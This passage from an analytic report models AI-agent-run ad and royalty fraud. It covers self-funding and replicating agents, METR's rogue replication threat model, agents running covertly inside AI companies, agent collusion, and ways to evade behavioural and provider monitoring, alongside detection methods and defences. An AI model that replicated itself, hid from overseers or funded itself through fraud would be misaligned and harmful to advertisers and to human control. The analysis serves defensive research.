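| Many small frauds, stricter checks | 5,000 | $40 | 90 | $18 million | $16 million |

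Lower costs raise the fraudsters' profit by 29% but don't increase advertisers' losses. Even if costs fell to zero, profit could rise only to $90 million. Cheap labour matters more if it draws in people who would not otherwise have committed fraud.

It takes 2,500 of the small frauds to match the income of the ten large ones, and 5,000 to double it. Each small fraud needs an account that can receive money. Getting that many accounts is feasible, since 3ve sent its bid requests through more than 60,000 seller accounts. But if advertising companies closed each account after 90 days and the fraudsters couldn't open new ones, income would fall by nine tenths.

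Many attempts would also earn nothing. In a forum discussion about making money from AI-generated influencers, one member bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried it would fail.

### When agents reinvest the money

In a third scenario, agents use their income to start more frauds without asking anyone. Hughes and colleagues call a future of largely autonomous criminal systems the "Stand-Alone Complex", but they saw only faint signs of it on the forums.

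Suppose ten agents each run one small fraud that makes a profit of $40 a day, and setting up another costs $1,200. Each fraud then makes enough to fund a new one every 30 days. At the end of each month, advertising companies close some of the accounts used for the frauds, and the profit from each surviving fraud funds another.

| Accounts closed each month | Frauds after two years | Income per month by then |
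|---|---|---|
| 20% | 792,000 | $951 million |
| 40% | 795 | $954,000 |
| 50% | 10 | $12,000 |
| 60% | none | $0 |

The closure rate matters more than any other assumption in these scenarios. At 40%, the frauds multiply almost eightyfold in two years, and at 60% they die out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a population of agents persists if it creates new copies faster than people shut them down.

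The table assumes that the money arrives every month, but advertising companies often pay after 60 days or more. If they also keep whatever they owe when they close an account, many frauds will never earn anything. The next table shows how many new frauds the average fraud can fund before its account is closed. The number of frauds grows only if this figure is above 1.

| Accounts closed each month | Paid at the end of each month | Paid 60 days later |
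|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

At a closure rate of 40%, the 60-day delay turns growth into decline. A human owner who took half the income would also cause a decline, because each fraud would fund 0.75 new ones instead of 1.5. Qu and colleagues expect agents that share income with their developers to appear before fully independent agents, because the income gives developers a reason to build them.

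### How falling prices limit growth

If 20% of accounts were closed each month, after two years the frauds would be earning more than $11 billion a year, about twice ANA's estimate of all losses to bots in 2019. Ad prices would fall long before then, because fraudsters compete for the same budgets.

Suppose advertisers have $1 million to spend and real people supply 100 million views, so a thousand views cost $10. Fraudsters then add fake views that nobody can distinguish from real ones. As in the earlier example, they pay $2.73 for household internet connections per thousand fake views. This example omits intermediaries' fees for simplicity.

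| Fake views | Price per thousand | Fraudsters' income | Cost of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $5.00 | $500,000 | $273,000 |
| 300 million | $2.50 | $750,000 | $819,000 |

Tripling the fake views raises income by half and turns a profit into a loss. A single operator would stop well before that point, but thousands of independent operators would keep adding views, because each can gain by doing so as long as the price is above their own costs. Operators with their own botnets could continue at lower prices, but they still can't take more than the $1 million.

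Hughes and colleagues describe something similar on the forums, where people who made money from ads on mass-produced websites complained from 2024 onwards that their income was falling. They blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries, which reduce visits to websites, and responded by using AI to produce more pages. In 2026, forum members often announced that they had finished a software project with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

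Stricter checks can also raise the costs that AI doesn't reduce. Since January 2026, forum members have talked much more about residential proxies and farms of real mobile phones, which they use to get around limits on how many accounts one device can have. Someone running a phone farm still has to buy the phones, even if an AI agent can write the software.

### Could agents pay for their own computing?

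METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a larger question in its "Rogue Replication Threat Model" in 2024: could AI systems escape human control and pay for their own computing through crime? Qu and colleagues analyse the finances of such agents, whether they earn their money legally or not. An agent can support itself if its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating costs:

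revenue ≥ AI model + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour, reported for MiniMax's M2.5 model. They also mention an agent that, according to a LinkedIn post, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, running a model for a week costs $168, which would leave about $32 of those earnings for other expenses.

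An agent could also rent chips and run a downloaded model itself. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price in November 2026 of $1.60 an hour for chips from 2020 to 2023, including Nvidia's H100. The newest chips cost $5.45 an hour, up from $2.12 two years earlier. Prices vary widely between companies, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Demand for AI has pushed rents up, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise for H100s. Qu and colleagues expected falling computing costs to make more kinds of agents viable, and a given task may still get cheaper if models become more efficient.

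At $1.60 per chip an hour, a server with eight chips costs $307 a day. The table shows how much computing agents could buy at different levels of fraud income if they spent all of that income on computing. One server can run several agents at once, so the last two columns are alternatives.

| Source of income | Per day | Agents at $1 an hour | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's streaming fraud | $3,200 | 133 | 10 |
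| Methbot | $7,800 | 325 | 25 |
| 3ve, one branch | $56,000 | 2,333 | 182 |
| 7% of ANA's worldwide total for 2019 | $1.1 million | 46,000 | 3,600 |

At 2026 prices, one successful ad fraud could pay for hundreds of agents, or a couple of thousand if it earned as much as 3ve. The true number would be lower because the fraud would have other expenses. Millions of agents seem unaffordable, since even the last row supports only 46,000, and only if they replace every other bot operator in the world.

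Getting started would be harder than covering the daily costs. If advertising companies pay after 60 days, running a hundred agents around the clock at $1 an hour each would cost $144,000 before the first payment arrives.

Qu and colleagues argue that shutdowns by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer without eliminating them, because the agents can spread across many companies and countries. This argument is weaker for ad fraud, because an advertising company can stop the agents' income by closing their payout accounts, without having to find their servers.

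They also accept that agents can't yet support themselves reliably, but argue that an agent only needs to be profitable at some narrow task, and only some of the time. Ad fraud could be such a task, because the agent would not have to find real customers.

Agents' abilities are improving quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that to copy itself and survive without help, an AI system would need to handle tasks that take people weeks. At the time, GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents now complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. They are significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents, all of which a long-running fraud requires.

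METR also examined whether agents inside AI companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a very small scale, but that they could not hide a large operation from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to stop it. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months. Such agents would use the company's own computers, so they would not need to earn money to pay for them.

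## Forecasting how detectable it would be

METR doubted that an agent could hide a large operation from an AI company that was actively looking for it. On the open web, no single company controls all the computers, so advertisers, platforms and banks each see only some of the visits and accounts. Whether they notice fraud run by AI agents depends on which of the clues that exposed ad-fraud botnets still work.

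| Clue | Example from the record | With capable AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copied pages | The shared page design in one branch of 3ve | Mostly gone |
| Repeated scripts and mechanical behaviour | Methbot's browser making 300 clicks in an hour | Weaker |
| Audiences that never buy | ZeroAccess's low conversion rates | Weaker for free sign-ups, intact for purchases |
| Shared infrastructure | BADBOX 3.0's proxies and device models | Intact |
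| Linked accounts | x402 wallets with the same first source of money | Intact |
| Money flowing to one owner | Michael Smith's royalties | Intact |
| Informants | Sergey Denisoff's statements to investigators | Fewer people, more written records |

### The clues that AI weakens

Copied pages are the easiest sign of fraud to eliminate, because a language model can write every site differently at almost no cost. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) predicts a similar change in fake social media accounts. Detectors usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, but AI agents can vary each account's slang, pictures and posting times.

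Mechanical behaviour is harder to remove. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website, and compared them with 56 students. The agents used real browsers, so the browsers' technical details were only moderately useful for identifying them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements almost perfectly distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and those that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, caught only one of the seven agents.

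None of these agents was trying to pass as human. A fraudster could tell his agents to type slowly and make mistakes, but he would still have to pay for them. Methbot's group received $3.50 per thousand views. At that price, an agent that costs $1 an hour would have to watch 286 paid ads an hour to break even, but only 120 thirty-second ads fit in an hour. A fraudster would therefore do better to have AI write many different scripts than to have it control each fake viewer. The scripts would vary more than Methbot's did, but each fake viewer would still be following one.

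### The clues that survive

An agent can invent new viewers but not new household internet connections. According to Zorz, about 40% of all requests sent under the name of one app that BADBOX 3.0's operators impersonated came from known residential proxies, and better software would not have changed that.

Accounts also need a source of money and a place to send their earnings. Smith's debit cards carried invented names, but he funded all of them from the same royalties, which were paid to him.

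Agents can fill in sign-up forms, so advertisers can no longer treat a free sign-up as good evidence of a customer. A purchase is better evidence because a fraudster has to spend money to fake it. If an advertiser pays 20 cents a click and 2% of real visitors spend $50, a fraudster would have to spend $1,000 to make 1,000 fake clicks look normal. Those clicks would earn him only $200, so he would lose money unless he could return the goods. Checking purchases doesn't help television advertisers, who can rarely connect a view with a sale.

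There is less evidence about informants. Denisoff told investigators what his network had earned, but none of the fourteen operations compared earlier is known to have been discovered because an accomplice talked. An operator who uses AI agents needs fewer accomplices, so fewer people could inform on him. But agents produce a lot of text. Smith's emails and Zhukov's chat logs became evidence against them, and an agent's saved instructions could become evidence against its owner.

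### When honest customers are machines too

Fraud filters have long been able to treat any machine as a non-customer, but this is becoming unreliable because people now send AI agents to shop for them.

*AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN's figures for October 2026. On the sites HUMAN protects, agents made 2.6 times as many requests as in September and about eight times as many as in August. Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of these requests. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September, alone made 59%. Most requests were for product and search pages, and only 1.9% reached a checkout.

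Those percentages are shares of agents' requests, not of all visits, and agents' share of all visits is much less certain. *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (MediaPost) reports HUMAN's statement that agents made up about 2% of the traffic it observed. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same HUMAN research, instead gives 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, which would be far fewer visits. Growth rates also vary. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic over the third quarter.

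Legitimate agents rarely identify themselves. Arkose Labs, another seller of fraud protection, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September carried no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). One agent, Muse, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. Another, Instinct, looked risky in 96.8% of its sessions because it uses techniques common among criminals, yet Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack.

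Suppose a site gets 1,000,000 visits, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent visits and wrongly flags 1% of visits by honest people. If it also flags 90% of visits by honest agents, its accuracy depends heavily on how many visits come from honest agents.

| Agents' share of honest visits | None | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent visits flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
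| Honest people flagged | 9,800 | 9,604 | 7,840 |
| Honest agents flagged | 0 | 17,640 | 176,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 40% | 9% |

The detector catches the same amount of fraud in all three columns, but in the last one, acting on its flags would turn away ten honest visitors for every fraudulent one.

Telling honest agents from fraudulent ones is mainly a problem for shops and banks, since the agents they turn away may belong to paying customers. An advertiser who wants human viewers can refuse to pay for views by any machine, honest or not. But if an advertising network closed publishers' accounts for having too many machine visitors, it would also close those of honest shopping sites that agents often visit. Streaming platforms have the easiest task, because few people have a reason to send an agent to listen to music for them.

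### Thousands of frauds too small to investigate

The branch of 3ve with financial records received $56,000 a day. The same income could come from 1,400 separate frauds that each earned $40 a day and used different websites, scripts and account names. If investigating one of them cost $5,000, that would be more than the fraud earned in four months. Pearce and colleagues had a similar problem with ZeroAccess, where many suspicious sellers sent too few clicks to judge.

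Splitting up a fraud hides it less well when one person collects all the money. He needs 1,400 payout accounts, and combining the proceeds creates the trail that the splitting was supposed to avoid. If 1,400 different people run the frauds, there is no such trail, though they may still rent the same proxies and buy the same tools.

Agents may also resemble each other more than their owners intend, because so many run on the same few models. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models found a small German wiki and used it to share answers to timed research tasks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the public records, which cover 3,103 labelled identities. The word "relay" appeared in 2,868 of 14,591 edits, and thousands of edits ended with the same style of signature.

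*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that nobody had asked to cooperate. Each lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which each agent copies whatever it happens to see reproduced most of the group's structure, including how the agents built their names. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that AI agents searching for the best spot on a map copied one another more than people did. The agents started from similar guesses and quickly lost what variety they had.

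Websites can exploit such habits. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell which of 14 models was controlling a browser from its clicks, scrolling and timing. The program scored up to 96% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Adding random delays made it much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed examples restored most of the accuracy. But it did hardly better than chance when the same models ran in control software missing from its training data. A fraudster who writes his own control software would therefore make his model hard to identify this way until somebody collected examples of that software in use.

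The bigger weakness is that two visitors with different owners may behave similarly because they use the same model. Muse's honest users, for example, have agents that behave alike. Schroeder and colleagues call the statistical traces of coordination "imperfect fingerprints" and expect operators to train their agents to imitate genuine crowds.

Careless analysts can also find coordination where there is none. Murtuza first picked pairs of edits by different agents, then tested whether an unusual number of the pairs came from different agents. All 2,286,667 did, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. The corrected test showed that agents tended to return to pages they had just edited themselves. The agents' messages showed that they had cooperated, but the first test could not have proved it. An advertising network that made the same mistake could accuse thousands of unconnected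 publishers of working together.

The argument about small frauds is therefore stronger when many different people run them than when one large fraud is disguised as many small ones. Investigators will probably miss most of the frauds that are run separately. Payment records look more promising than behaviour for detecting a large fraud in disguise, since they have already helped to convict people.

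### Five defences and their gaps

| Defence | Cost | Privacy objection | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identity | Agent companies and websites all have to adopt it | Sites could follow one person's agent from visit to visit | Fraudsters' agents needn't sign |
| Identity checks at payout | Slower sign-up, and some honest people lack documents | Anonymous writers and musicians must reveal themselves to the payer | Borrowed names and resellers |
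| Delayed payment | Honest sellers wait for their money | Small, unless companies keep viewing records for longer | Frauds that nobody notices before payday |
| Pooled data | Competitors have to share records | The records could reveal a household's devices and viewing | Companies that don't take part |
| Monitoring by AI providers | Staff, and honest customers blocked by mistake | Providers read their customers' work | Models that run on the fraudster's own computers |

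Signatures mostly help to clear honest agents. In the example where agents make a fifth of honest visits, 9% of the flags were right. If 90% of honest agents signed their requests and the detector let them through, 41% of flags would be right, provided no fraudster signed as well. If only half signed, 16% would be. An agent's name without a signature is weak evidence of who sent the request. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports that many requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. Lists of familiar agents also go out of date quickly. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's Comet browser made 47% of agent requests in May 2026 and 3.6% in October.

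Identity checks at payout require something AI can't easily produce. Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks endanger privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people verify their identity and still post anonymously. That would suit payouts, because only the company sending the money has to know who receives it.

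Delaying payment protects buyers more when they discover a fraud quickly. If a fraud earns steadily and buyers discover it after 12 months, the median in past cases, a 60-day delay lets them withhold a sixth of its income. If they discover it after three months, they can withhold two thirds.

Pooling data could bring that date forward. HUMAN's partners against the television botnet of 2021 included Google, Roku and the ad-buying platform The Trade Desk, according to The Drum. But companies that earn money from traffic have mixed incentives to measure it honestly. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures behind platforms' revenue, and propose excluding platforms from advertising markets if they don't comply with detection rules. A MediaPost commentary from October 2026, *Will We Permit Malicious Bots To Roam The Agentic Ad Ecosystem?*, raised the possibility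 that the advertising industry doesn't want to remove bad bots.

AI providers can see the instructions behind a visit, which advertisers never see. A request to watch the same videos from 500 accounts is suspicious even if the mouse movements look human. A careful operator would try to hide such requests by splitting the work between providers or using a downloaded model for the revealing parts.

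Identity checks and delayed payment would probably be the most effective combination, because they work however convincing the fake customers are. They also affect how much the frauds can grow. In the earlier scenario where agents reinvested their income, the frauds died out once companies closed more than half the accounts each month, provided the agents couldn't easily replace those accounts.

### How long these frauds would last

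These forecasts are for frauds run mainly by AI agents that begin in 2027 or 2028, take at least $1 million and eventually come to light. Both durations are measured from the first fraudulent income, and each percentage is the chance that the median case falls within the range.

| Type of fraud | Time to notice | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 3 to 12 months (60%) | 12 to 30 months (55%) |
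| Streaming royalties | 3 to 12 months (55%) | 18 to 48 months (50%) |
| Stolen card payments | Under 1 month (80%) | 3 to 18 months (50%) |

The older advertising cases took a median of 12 months to notice and 34 months to stop. The forecast is somewhat shorter because detection companies now see traffic from many exchanges and can tell their customers to stop buying the same day. It isn't much shorter, because BADBOX's operators have come back twice and people who know about a fraud have often taken more than a year to end it.

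The royalty forecast relies heavily on Smith's case, and one case is a weak basis for any range. A distributor challenged him about five months after he calculated what his bots could earn, but he continued for almost six more years. Platforms have since tightened their rules, so a similar scheme should end sooner.

Cardholders can spot a stolen payment on their next statement, but stopping the income would probably take much longer, because most sellers in McCoy and colleagues' study who lost an account after a complaint went on to use another. Sham sales with genuine cards would take longer to notice than stolen payments.

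Small frauds need a separate forecast because most will never appear in any list of cases. Advertising companies will probably close, within 90 days, fewer than half of the accounts that earn $40 a day from fake views (70% confidence). Researchers could test this with the companies' permission by opening 100 such accounts, sending them fake visitors and returning the money. If the companies closed 50 or more within 90 days, the forecast would be wrong, and so would much of the argument that small frauds are safe.

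The advertising or royalty forecast would fail if the median for five or more dated cases of that type fell outside its range. Checking this requires companies to publish when the income began. The card forecast would fail if stolen-card frauds commonly ran for more than a month before the first complaint. That could happen if people let their agents make hundreds of small purchases and stopped reading their statements.
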